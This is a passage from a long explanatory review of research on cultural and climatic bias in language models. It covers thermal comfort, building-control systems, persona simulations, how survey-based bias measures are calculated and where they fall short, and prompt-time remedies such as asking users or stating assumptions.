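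If a model failed such a test, it would probably not be for lack of knowledge about the world's climates. Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked models for the average July temperature at 15,395 points on land. GPT-5's typical error was 3.5 °C overall and 1.9 °C at places below 500 metres in elevation. By the adaptive comfort formula, those errors would shift a recommendation by only about 1.1 °C and 0.6 °C. But errors rose by 27% on average when the researchers gave coordinates without naming the country, region or city.

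So a model like GPT-5 has most of what it needs to work out that a comfortable room in Singapore is warmer than one in Leeds. The July test doesn't measure whether it makes that connection when someone asks about her bedroom.

### "Warm" without a thermometer

No published study seems to have compared how models use "hot", "cold" or the names of the seasons with how people use them, country by country. In the closest study, *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* (2021), Misra and Rayz tested RoBERTa, an older language model from 2019 that could judge whether one sentence follows from another. They gave it sentences such as "It is 70 degrees in the living room" and measured how strongly it inferred that the room was freezing, cold, cool, warm or hot. They tested 13,410 pairs of sentences, with temperatures in Fahrenheit, in Celsius or with no unit.

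When a temperature had no unit, RoBERTa's judgements were closer to those it made for Fahrenheit (a typical difference of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those for Celsius (0.16). Misra and Rayz suspect that this is because much of its training text, such as pages from Reddit, was American-influenced. RoBERTa also handled Celsius worse than Fahrenheit. It leaned more towards "cold" than "hot" at 50 °C, which is hotter than almost any place on Earth gets.

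Newer models in CAPRI mostly answered in metric units. A model's default units don't show whose sensations it describes, because people in Leeds and Singapore both use Celsius but disagree about how warm 26 °C feels.

Better evidence of a misplaced baseline comes from comparisons across time. *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026) tested how six language models judged the warmth of the weather in German texts from several centuries. All six judged it too warm, by amounts that depended on the era, and the error remained when the researchers removed clues to the date. The study attributes this to the models applying a later period's expectations to the text. It hasn't yet ruled out that words such as "severe frost" have changed their meaning, or that human readers would make the same mistake. But if this explanation is right, the models interpreted one population's words for weather by another's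 idea of normal, and the same problem would affect how they interpret "cool" when an Indonesian uses it.

Tests about seasons tend to assume a particular climate. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) acknowledges that its materials link December with cold weather, which assumes a northern country with a temperate or continental climate. *TimeSpot* (2026) asks models to guess from a photograph whether it is spring, summer, autumn or winter. Summer was the easiest to identify, with one model right 85% of the time. The study suggests that some of the errors arise because four seasons don't match how plants grow in every region. The four categories hardly apply in Singapore, for example, where it is hot all year.

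### How these judgements reach a building

If a chatbot misjudges what bedroom temperature is comfortable, it gives one person bad advice, but a model that helps run a building can apply the same mistake to everyone inside. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air-conditioning. They judged none of the systems ready for industry now, three close to ready, and 63 suitable only for research.

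The review places simulated occupants firmly in the research group. Engineers have a language model play office workers in a computer simulation of the building, instead of asking real workers whether they are cold. The review says this rests on "uncalibrated assumptions" about how well a model's words capture people's thermal preferences. TCEval gives some idea of the risk. Simulated workers who kept answering "neutral" would accept almost any temperature, so the engineers would see few complaints until real people moved in.

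Sometimes researchers supply the preferences themselves. In *Negotiating Comfort* (2025), simulated family members with different personalities negotiate over the heating, each with a written preference for warmth or cold. In early trials, when the model had no reference for plausible settings, it sometimes proposed 1 or 100 degrees. The final settings therefore depend partly on what the researchers thought a normal home was like.

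A language model's idea of comfort can also affect a building's temperature through the rule used to train its controller. Many experimental controllers learn by trial and error, earning points for saving energy and keeping people comfortable, and some engineers now have a language model write the rule that awards the points. If the rule treated 20 to 24 °C as comfortable, the controller would learn to cool a building in Singapore to temperatures that many people there find cold, even if no one asked the model about Singapore. *OccuReward* (2026) points out that most research on these rules measures totals for the whole building, such as cost or carbon, rather than which groups of occupants are uncomfortable.

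Other systems define comfort with a formula. In *ThermoLLM*, Bhatt, Lin and colleagues (2026) had an OpenAI model, which they call GPT Sol-6, choose heating and cooling settings every 15 minutes for a simulated five-zone office. They simulated a week in January and a week in June with weather from Chicago, New York and Arizona. They counted conditions as comfortable if the PMV was between −0.5 and +0.5.

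ThermoLLM did well by this measure. In Chicago in January, occupied rooms were outside the band 5% of the time, compared with 62% under a fixed seasonal schedule. In Arizona in June, the schedule did slightly better, with rooms outside the band 8% of the time, compared with 10% under ThermoLLM. But when energy use was included, ThermoLLM ranked first of five controllers in all six tests.

The simulation applied the same band everywhere and the same clothing values, 0.5 clo in summer and 1.0 in winter. It thus assumes that office workers in Arizona dress as warmly in January as those in Chicago. *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV* also found that the formula's accuracy varies strongly between climates, and that a simple model based on air temperature alone predicted votes better. A controller that scores well on the formula may therefore still leave occupants uncomfortable.

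One advantage of a fixed band over a model's own judgement is that anyone can read and change it. An engineer in Singapore who thinks 1.0 clo is absurd can replace the number, but she would have a much harder time finding out what "comfortable" means in a language model's answers.

The most reassuring evidence comes from Office-in-the-Loop, a trial described by Neubauer and colleagues. A model chose settings for a real office over two periods totalling about seven and a half weeks, using feedback from the people who worked there. Energy use fell by 47.9%, and Bhatt and colleagues report that dissatisfaction with comfort fell by 26.3%. The workers could correct the model if it started with the wrong idea of a warm room. For systems that learn people's preferences, Neubauer and colleagues want a trial that lasts at least one full heating or cooling season, because preferences may change over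 time.

### Playing a delivery rider in the heat

City planners have a similar reason to simulate people, since surveys on hot streets are slow and expensive. *Evaluation of Thermal Comfort in Urban Commercial Space* (2025) used GPT-4o to rate 558 summer street images from a shopping district in Harbin, in the far north-east of China, on a scale from 0 (extremely uncomfortable) to 1 (extremely comfortable).

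The researchers first had GPT-4o rate the pictures without taking on a persona, and asked 50 experts to rate 167 of them. The two sets of scores correlated highly (.815). Since the experts were also judging from pictures, this shows that they and GPT-4o agree about which streets *look* comfortable. GPT-4o's explanations mentioned shade and greenery most often and moving air least often, as one would expect from photographs.

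GPT-4o then rated the streets while playing each of eight heat-sensitive characters. Diego, a food delivery rider, had the lowest median score, at 0.4, and Nina, a community health worker, had the highest, at 0.6. The study concludes that the method captures real differences between social groups. But the researchers didn't compare Diego's scores with those of real delivery riders, or Nina's with those of real health workers, so the study shows only that the characters' scores differ. The .815 comes from the ratings without characters, so it doesn't support the conclusion either.

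Some of the differences were also written into the prompts. The description of Lucy, an estate agent, says that she prioritises comfort and may prefer air-conditioned routes. When her answers show concern about shade and heat, the model is partly repeating what the researchers wrote. The characters, with names like Diego, Hassan and Marcus, are also an odd choice to represent the people who walk through Harbin every day.

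Other work has compared simulated people with real ones. In *Navigating Heat Exposure*, Ma, Zhang and Cai (2025) had Gemini 2.0 choose walking routes as eight heat-sensitive characters, and they report that its choices agreed well with a questionnaire survey. *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior* (2026) checked simulated daily activities against a survey of 603 people in the Philadelphia area during the July 2024 heatwave. Both comparisons concern behaviour, and realistic behaviour doesn't guarantee realistic sensations, because two people may take the same shady route when one is mildly warm and the other is close to collapse.

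*Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) gives a more basic reason to doubt that a description can give a model someone's senses. Chen told 14 models that they had low vision and asked them to recognise things in photographs. Their accuracy didn't change, although blurring the photographs lowered it, as it does for people. The models could estimate how blur affects people when asked, but they didn't apply this when playing someone with low vision. Chen tested sight and hearing, not heat. If heat works the same way, GPT-4o's Diego reflects what people write about delivery riders in summer and has little connection to how hot a rider gets.

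### Streets described by nobody in particular

Comfort in the wider sense includes whether a place feels safe, pleasant or dull. For *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models* (2026), Zhao, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 3,000 street scenes from around the world. Each model described every scene eight times, once with no cultural identity and once from the viewpoint of each of seven world regions, for a total of 72,000 descriptions.

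The researchers converted the descriptions into embeddings and measured the distance between each regional version and the one without an identity, where 0 means no difference. The European and North American version was closest, with an average distance of 0.134, compared with 0.174 for the other six. It was closest for all three models and for the additional open models the researchers tried.

The models also scored the scenes for safety, liveliness, wealth, beauty, boredom and depression. These scores changed least when the models took a European or North American viewpoint and most when they took a sub-Saharan African one. Wealth and safety scores changed more than beauty scores.

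The distances have two possible explanations, which can both be true and can't be separated using distances alone. The more obvious one is that a description from no particular person's viewpoint is really a Western one. The model may also exaggerate when told to see a street as an African would, adding markets, dust and community spirit because it associates them with the label. That would increase the distance from the plain description even if the plain description weren't especially Western.

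A comparison with British writing gives some reason to doubt the models' regional voices. The researchers compared the models' descriptions of 1,000 photographs from Geograph, a volunteer project that documents Britain and Ireland, with the volunteers' own. Telling the models to take a British viewpoint moved their descriptions closer to the volunteers', but only by 0.005 to 0.016, which left a distance of about 0.52. The models' descriptions were also far more positive, scoring between 0.82 and 0.98 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the volunteers' scored 0.39. Some of that gap may come from the task, since someone documenting a road junction has little reason to praise it.

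The human descriptions also varied much more. Zhao and colleagues then looked at pairs of streets from an earlier study that had measured the preferences of men and women, different age groups and people from different countries. In 81.7% of cases, a model chose the same street for every group it was compared with. It reproduced the groups' actual choices in only 2.2%.

Warmth is not one of the six qualities, so applying these results to temperature is an inference. But in both the street scenes and TCEval, the models' answers were more uniform than people's, and a model told who it was speaking for still failed to reproduce how those people differ.

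## How is cultural bias measured, and how far can the results be trusted?

Researchers have four main ways to test a chatbot for cultural bias, such as an idea of a warm bedroom that comes from places like Leeds. A model can do well on one test and badly on another.

| Kind of test | Version for the bedroom | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge quiz | "At what temperature do people in Singapore usually set their bedroom air-conditioning?" | Whether the model gives the right answer for a named place |
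| Survey comparison | Ask the model questions that people in many countries have answered | Whose answers the model's are closest to |
| Open question | "What is a comfortable temperature for a bedroom?" | Which place's answer the model gives by default |
| Distance from the default | Ask for a description of a comfortable bedroom, once with no country named and once for each of several countries | Which of the model's own descriptions is most like its default |

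Quizzes such as BLEnD are easy to mark, but their questions name the place, so they don't test what a model assumes by default. LocQA and CROQ test this with open questions. Measuring the distance from the default, as in the study of street scenes, requires no human data, but it compares the model only with itself.

Researchers can compare a model's answers with survey responses person by person or country by country. In *Performance and biases of Large Language Models in public opinion simulation*, Qu and Wang (2024) compared them person by person. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo details such as the age, education and social class of real survey respondents from six countries, and asked whether each would put the environment or economic growth first. The model's predictions were more accurate for Western, English-speaking and developed countries, notably the United States. Most later studies compare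 a model's answers with national averages.

### Calculating a survey distance

Comparing a model with a country requires a number for how far apart two sets of answers are. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, uses a common one, the mean squared difference:

distance = (1/n) × Σ (model's answer − people's average answer)²

Here n is the number of questions, and all answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. Squaring the differences makes them all positive and gives large ones more weight.

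Suppose a model and people in two cities rate their agreement with three statements. The figures are invented.

| Statement | Model | Leeds | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bedroom at 26 °C is too warm | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| A fan is enough on a hot night | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Air-conditioned rooms are usually too cold | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The model differs from Leeds by 0.1 on every statement, so its distance from Leeds is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.01. Its distance from Singapore is (0.25 + 0.04 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.11.

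These numbers are hard to interpret without a human baseline. In the World Values Survey, Libovický found a distance of 0.009 between the United States and the United Kingdom, and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. The invented model is therefore about as close to Leeds as the United States is to the United Kingdom, and farther from Singapore than Germany is from Iran.

The first statement accounts for three-quarters of the distance from Singapore. If the researcher had replaced it with one on which residents of the two cities agree, most of the apparent bias would have disappeared, because the measured distance always depends on which questions are asked.

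### Everyday norms in 90 societies

The fullest recent comparison of AI answers with survey data is about manners. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios, such as arguing at a party or kissing in a public park, from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked four models to estimate each society's average rating.

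| Model | Size of differences between societies (1 = correct) | Correlation with the real pattern | Shortfall removed by local-language prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | .27 | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | .24 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | .23 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | .33 | 22% |

The first column of figures measures compression. For each scenario, the researchers divided the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies by that of the real averages, then averaged the results. In all four models' estimates, societies differed on average less than half as much as they really do.

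The next column gives the correlation, which shows whether a model correctly identified which societies are more accepting. If three societies rate a scenario −1, 0 and +1, and a model estimates −0.5, 0 and +0.5, its compression is 0.5 but its correlation is a perfect 1. The tested models' estimates were wrong about both the size of the differences between societies and which societies are more accepting.

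Within a single society, the models spread their ratings across scenarios more widely than people did, so general caution doesn't explain the compression. These ratings also followed people's ratings closely, with average correlations of .83 to .87. The models could tell acceptable from unacceptable behaviour quite well, but they were much worse at estimating how acceptability changes from one society to another.

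The models did better on some behaviours than others. GPT-5's correlation with the real pattern was .62 for kissing and .07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more about cultural differences in behaviour that might seem vulgar, which would be another case of reporting bias. If they are right, models may also be poor at estimating how societies differ in their feelings about a warm bedroom, because that is as ordinary a subject as talking. The study didn't test that, and it covered only 15 behaviours.

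The main prompts were in English, but the researchers repeated the task in the language of the local survey for 16 societies and 30 of the scenarios. GPT-5.4's compression figure rose from 0.41 to 0.72, closing 53% of the gap to the correct value of 1. Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 0.41 to 0.82.

Larger differences aren't necessarily more accurate, though. Claude's correlation with the real pattern rose only from .24 to .29. Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a useful check because people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the real differences between the two countries, in English or in Arabic.

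The researchers also asked the models for ratings without naming a society. For three of the models, the answers were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's answers were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. The models' answers matched Americans' actual survey responses less well, with the United States ranking between 4th and 24th closest of 90 societies, depending on the model.

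The human data have weaknesses too. Participants were volunteers, and on average 70% of a society's sample were students. The high share of students probably doesn't explain the poor correlations. When the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about university students and compared its estimates with students' answers, the correlation was .30, compared with .28 for the general question.

### Family advice and the reversal for Japan

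People are more likely to ask a chatbot for advice than to have it fill in a questionnaire. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) therefore tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or leave ageing parents for a job abroad. The prompts covered ten countries. Some were in English and others in the local language, and some included a sentence such as "I am from India".

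Two other models rated each of the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a score for the country's values, taken from the World Values Survey. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey score. The gap was 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. Only Japan had a negative gap (−0.43), meaning the advice was more collectivist than the survey score. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to an outdated stereotype of Japan in the training text.

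The paper's own figures suggest another explanation. Advice for Japanese users had an average rating of about 3.7, almost the same as advice for Chinese and Mexican users. Japan differs in its survey score, which averages about 4.1. For four of the ten dilemmas, that score is 5.00, the top of the scale, so even the most individualist advice could not produce a positive gap.

Jeripity Venkata explains a score of 5.00 as a national average at the very end of the survey's answer scale. That would require everyone surveyed in a country to give the same extreme answer, which is hard to believe. More probably, the calculation rescaled the scores so that the lowest and highest countries fell at the ends of the scale. In that case, 5.00 means only "the highest of the countries compared", and a gap of zero doesn't mean that the advice fits local values. The reversal also appeared in a check that left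 out the marriage and gender dilemmas, but that check still included two of the four scores of 5.00.

The positive gaps for Nigeria and India depend on the same calculation. Directly comparing the ratings of the advice avoids the problem. Answers to the American version in English, with no country stated, averaged 4.23, while answers for Indian users averaged about 3.0. The models evidently adjusted their advice, but these figures can't show whether they adjusted it by the right amount.

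Using models as judges adds another uncertainty. The judges' instructions included the user's country, so a judge that associates Nigeria with collectivism might rate the same paragraph differently when the user is described as Nigerian. Giving the judges identical answers with different country names would test for this, but the study reports no such test. The two judges' ratings had a correlation of only .575, and no people rated the answers. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the judges may share the bias of the models they were rating. LocQA's judge had an easier task, because recognising a phone code takes much less judgement than deciding how individualist some advice is.

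### Metaphors for time and death

Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, measured how much a model's metaphors for a named culture differ from its default metaphors, the ones it writes when no culture is named. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to complete sentences such as "Time is like…" for time, death, success, family and freedom. Each prompt named the United States, Japan, China, India, Brazil or no culture. They ran each combination 20 times and used embeddings to compare the resulting 600 metaphors, all in English.

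For each concept, they tested whether the default metaphors were closer to the American ones or to those of each other country. That makes 20 comparisons:

| Concept | Default closer to the United States than to | Default closer to another country than to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Time | India, Brazil | – |
| Death | China, India, Brazil | – |
| Success | – | Japan |
| Family | – | – |
| Freedom | India | Brazil |

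The other 12 comparisons showed no clear difference. The American lean is convincing for death and fairly convincing for time. The results for success and freedom were barely statistically significant, and one or two of 20 comparisons could easily reach significance by chance. The results also come from a single model, so they support little more than the claim that some concepts lean American.

Even the lean in the metaphors for death could come partly from exaggeration about the named countries, as with the street scenes. Of the 20 metaphors for death in India, 17 used the image of a clay pot breaking and releasing the air inside it, and most of the Chinese ones described a leaf falling back to its roots. Eriksson and colleagues could check for such exaggeration because they had real ratings to compare with the models' estimates.

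### Forcing a choice

*LocQA* lets a model answer "it depends", but many tests don't. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions to ten models and demanded a choice between people or places. In one, Spain and India have equally talented football teams, and the model must say in a single word who will win. The bias score is:

score = 10 × (answers that choose a side / all answers)

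GPT-3.5 scored 9.5, GPT-4o 5.8 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5. A model that always chose the European side would score 10, but so would one that chose between the sides at random. A model that chose the European side 25 times and declined to answer the other 75 questions would score only 2.5, despite never choosing the other side.

The score measures how readily a model picks a side when told to, not whether it favours a region. The study describes it as a screening tool that gives an upper estimate of bias, but counting which regions the models chose would have made it much more informative. The tests date from July to September 2024 and used one attempt per question, so they reveal little about current models.

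Removing the neutral option from a question can create a preference that the model doesn't otherwise express. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries. It ranked some nationalities above others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale.

A neutral option doesn't always make the test fairer, because some real tasks force a choice. A thermostat has to be set to a number, and someone who asks how warm to keep her bedroom usually wants a number too. If a model selects "no preference" in a questionnaire but recommends 18 °C to everyone, the recommendation is the better guide to what users will get. Forced choices are reasonable in tests of such tasks, as long as the researcher records the model's choices and varies the order of the options.

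### Changing the wording

Khan and colleagues also gave 180 opinion questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and changed only the format, either reversing the order of the answers or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the models' average answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. Reordering the options alone could therefore move a model from one country's position to another's.

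The method of picking an answer matters just as much. Libovický compared answers from four small open models with Americans' answers. When Mistral 7B wrote out its reasoning first and many answers were sampled, its distance from Americans was 0.022, which is typical of two Western countries. When it wrote out its reasoning on the same questions but always used the most likely continuation, the distance was 0.188, far more than between Germany and Iran. Libovický estimates that a stable result takes about 100 samples, while most earlier studies used between one and ten.

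The tone of the instructions can also affect the results. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, placed models on the Inglehart–Welzel map of values using ten survey questions and 30 versions of the instructions, which were neutral, friendly or combative. Changing the tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.4 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between countries, but moved Qwen 2.5 3B by no more than 0.11.

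They then calculated how much of the variation was noise:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, or 42%. This is a good reason not to rank models by their exact positions. It is a weaker objection to the claim that models in general lean towards the West, because the ratio's denominator measures how much the models differ from each other. If all 12 models gave nearly the same American answer, the denominator would be close to zero, and even a little noise would push the ratio above 1, which counts as failing the test.

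Nguyen and Ahmad still found a Western lean. Under neutral instructions, all ten models they could place fell in the half of the map representing self-expression, as in earlier work, even though the models came from American, European and Chinese developers. Half the map covers a wide range of positions, however, and two small Qwen models landed well away from the rest. Two other models couldn't be placed because they refused some questions. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, refused those about homosexuality and abortion. Such topics separate countries most clearly on the map, so refusals remove some of the most useful evidence.

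Khan and colleagues write that their results should not be taken to show that tests of this kind are "fundamentally invalid". They recommend that researchers publish their plans before running a test, so that they can't pick the format that gives the most striking result.

In their study of everyday norms, Eriksson and colleagues first explored GPT-5's answers, then registered a prediction that three other models would also compress the differences between societies. All three did. They also tried two other prompts, one with a more direct question and one with a scale from 0 to 100. Across the four models and three prompts, the compression figure stayed between 0.39 and 0.55. This makes the compression much harder to dismiss as an accident of wording than a single model's position on a map.

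### The right average and the wrong people

A survey distance can be small even when a model describes nobody accurately. In the invented example, people in Leeds gave an average agreement of 0.7 that a 26 °C bedroom is too warm. Suppose half of them answered 0.4 and the other half 1.0. A model that always answered 0.7 would have a distance of zero from Leeds on that question but match no one there.

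Models can also misrepresent how answers to different questions are linked. People who want religion to play a stronger role in society may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home, but many hold only one of these views. Libovický measured how strongly answers to each pair of questions were linked, among people and across repeated runs of a model, then calculated the distance between the two patterns. Distances between countries ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. The Mistral 7B set-up that best matched American averages had a distance of 1.62, because its answers were too tightly linked.

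Repeated runs of one model aren't really equivalent to different people, so the patterns are unlikely to match perfectly. But the result is a reason not to treat a close average as proof that a model can stand in for a population.

Answers near the middle of a scale cause a related problem. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models gave very similar answers for different countries, near the middle on almost every measure. A country whose people give middling answers will then seem well represented, even if the model has no specific information about it. The study therefore judged models both by how close their answers were to people's real answers and by how far they moved away from the global average.

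Most of these tests also treat a country as a culture. In *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, Mwesigwa (2025) argues that culture changes and depends on relationships, so fixed national scores risk stereotyping the people they describe. Mwesigwa suggests that researchers start by asking "when is culture?" rather than "what is culture?" The paper offers no experiment or replacement test, but its objection fits the evidence that culture explains little of the variation in which simple smells people like, and that the indoor temperatures people find comfortable change with recent weather.

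Whether it makes sense to group people by country depends on the question. It does for LocQA's questions about emergency numbers, because governments set those numbers. For a question about a warm bedroom, researchers could group people by climate and by whether they have air-conditioning, then check how much more nationality explains. A user in Singapore who sleeps under a fan may have more in common with someone in Jakarta who does the same than with a neighbour who keeps her bedroom at 20 °C, and a test based on national averages would not show that.

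## What can be done when the question is asked?

Users can change a model's answers by adding information to the question, without retraining the model. Companies that build chatbots can do the same in the instructions they write for the model to read before the user's message. The simplest approach is to name the country or culture the answer should fit, which researchers call cultural prompting.

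### Naming the country

Yan Tao and colleagues ran the best-known test, reported in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They asked five OpenAI models, released between 2020 and 2024, the ten survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map of values. Each model answered first as "an average human being", then as one born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. The researchers placed the answers on the map and measured their distance from the answers of each country's people.

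| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries and territories that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71% |

For the three newer models, naming the country improved the match for 71 to 81% of countries and territories, but that share is a poor guide to the size of the improvement. GPT-3's average distance barely fell, even though its match improved for 80% of them. GPT-4o improved for fewer, but some of its gains were very large, with Jordan's distance falling from 4.10 to 0.36.

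When the prompt named the country, Finland's distance from GPT-4o's answers rose from 0.20 to 2.43. The default answers already matched Finland so well that there was almost no room for improvement, but 2.43 is as large as GPT-4o's average error when no country is named. The model evidently described Finns less accurately when asked to answer as a Finn than when asked to answer as an average human being. Taiwan's distance also rose, from 2.40 to 3.94, even though the default answers had matched it poorly.

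Luther and Brown found a similar mixture in newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. They used a different values questionnaire and named six countries. Naming the country reduced the total distance from people's real scores for seven of the eight models. DeepSeek V3.1's total fell 24%, from 1,037 to 792 (Luther and Brown give 31%, apparently because they divided by the smaller number). Llama 3.1's total rose 27%.

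France was the clearest failure. When told to answer for France, all eight models gave answers closer to American scores than to French ones. GPT-5's answers, for example, were 159 points from the French scores and 75 from the American ones. The amount of writing about a country doesn't reliably predict whether naming it will help, since one might expect models to know France and Finland better than Jordan.

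Both studies concern values. In *DiSCo*, Arora, Saraogi and colleagues (2026) tested choices about everyday life. They rewrote 304 of BLEnD's questions about food, family and leisure so that they named no country, and gave each question four options, each ordinary in a different place. Six models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, had to pick one.

When the prompt gave no location, British options received 18% of the models' choices and American ones 17%, after the researchers corrected for how often each place's options appeared. Ethiopian and Northern Nigerian options received 3% each. An even split among the 12 places would give each 8%. When the prompt gave the user's location, the models picked the local option 43 to 57% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Adding an instruction that the user wanted a "locally appropriate, familiar realistic choice"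 raised this to 50 to 66%.

Even when given the location and explicitly asked for something local, the models chose another place's option at least a third of the time. Some of these choices may be harmless, since a Greek snack could be familiar in Spain too. But giving the location helped least for Northern Nigeria, Ethiopia and Assam, whose options the models also chose least by default.

Arora and colleagues also conclude that the instructions widened the gap between well-documented places and these three from 10–12 percentage points to 15–19. The two figures probably aren't comparable. If the second were a gap in shares of all choices, DeepSeek would have given at least 70% of its choices to four of the 12 places. It could hardly have done that, because the requests covered all 12 and it chose the requested place 66% of the time. The second figure looks more like a difference in how often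 the model followed the instructions.

Other additions to the prompt have helped in narrower tests. Miao and colleagues found that models chose better units when told to infer the user's background first. In the study of everyday norms, prompts in local languages made the estimated differences between societies larger, but not much more accurate.

### Four answers about a bedroom

Cultural prompting requires someone to specify the culture. If a user asks only whether 26 °C is too warm for a bedroom, a model can do at least four things other than answer from its default without saying so.

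| Response | What the model could write |
|---|---|
| Ask | "Where do you live, and does the room have air-conditioning?" |
| State the assumption | "Assuming you live somewhere cool, such as Britain, 26 °C is on the warm side. In a tropical country it would be an ordinary setting." |
| Give a range | "It depends on the weather you are used to. When it is about 10 °C outside, people tend to be comfortable at around 21 °C indoors. When it is about 30 °C outside, they tend to prefer around 27 °C. These figures come mostly from offices, and people vary by several degrees." |
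| Look up local data | "Singapore's government encourages people to set air-conditioning to 25 °C or higher, so 26 °C fits its advice. That target is meant to save energy, so choose a cooler setting if you sleep badly." |

The last answer is possible only if the model already knows that the user is in Singapore. The others work without that knowledge.

### Asking

Models rarely ask clarifying questions unless told to. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and two open models ambiguous general-knowledge questions and ambiguous requests for database queries and charts. A program played the user, with a fixed list of preferences, and revealed a preference only when the model asked about it or got it wrong. Without instructions about ambiguity, all four models mostly answered immediately.

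The researchers then told GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it detected an ambiguity. On the general-knowledge questions, its wrong assumptions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but the average conversation grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2. GPT-5.4 also asked nearly two questions per conversation that it had already asked or that the user had already answered. The share of conversations with no wrong assumption and no repeated or irrelevant question fell from 32% to 25%. For charts, however, that share rose from 20% to 30%.

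A more careful instruction, which the researchers refined by reviewing 600 conversations, raised the share to 39% for the general-knowledge questions and 32% for charts, with about two turns per conversation. Much of the downside of asking therefore comes from doing it badly. None of the requests tested cultural assumptions, and simulated users, unlike real ones, never abandon a conversation. But the bedroom question has only one or two important unknowns, so a single good question would probably be enough.

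A chatbot that remembers past conversations might not need to ask. Okite and colleagues tested this with 895 questions that depended on the user's age, location, religion or culture, where the clue was in an earlier conversation about something else. Many memory systems search for past conversations on a similar topic, so a search for "bedroom temperature" could miss a chat about Singaporean income tax that suggests where the user lives. One such system had the useful conversation among its first five results less than 1% of the time, and the best system did so only 3% of the time. The researchers deliberately chose the conversations least similar to the questions, so everyday results should be better.

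### Stating the assumption or giving a range

If the system states its assumption, every user the assumption fits avoids the delay. If it also explains what would change in the tropics, as in the table, many of the other users won't have to write again either.

No one seems to have directly tested how well stating the assumption works for users. A test would have to measure whether people notice the assumption and correct it when it is wrong. Stating assumptions would at least reveal the unstated Western ones that *LUCid* found.

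Giving a range of answers goes further, because it avoids choosing a setting. *UnWEIRDing LLM Entity Recommendations* (Kumar and Mhatre, 2025), presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, is the closest test of this. Kumar and Mhatre asked models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for three examples of each of 44 kinds of thing, such as people, buildings and products. They scored the answers by how WEIRD the examples' countries of origin were.

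Without special instructions, the answers to 80% of the questions counted as WEIRD. A request for "demographically diverse examples" lowered this share to 58%. Adding a prompt to think about how to avoid bias lowered it to 52.5%, the best result. A warning about discrimination and its legal consequences was the least effective, lowering it only to 69%. For products, the share fell only from 100% to 90%, which is discouraging for questions about everyday life.

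These figures are probably too favourable, because Kumar and Mhatre ran each question three times and counted the least WEIRD answer. Many of the new examples also came from India and China, so an answer can become less Western and still leave out most of the world. Another method is to ask the same question with several cultural prompts, in several languages, and combine the answers. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) cites evidence that this produces more varied perspectives, but notes that studies using value surveys have found only limited gains in matching people's real values.

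An answer about comfortable bedroom temperatures is more useful if it organises them by outdoor temperature rather than by country. A reader in Singapore could then find the range that applies to her without revealing where she lives. A list of temperatures from Finland, India and Brazil would be diverse, but she couldn't tell which one applied to her. Organising by outdoor temperature also fits the evidence better, because comfort changes with recent weather.

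### Looking it up

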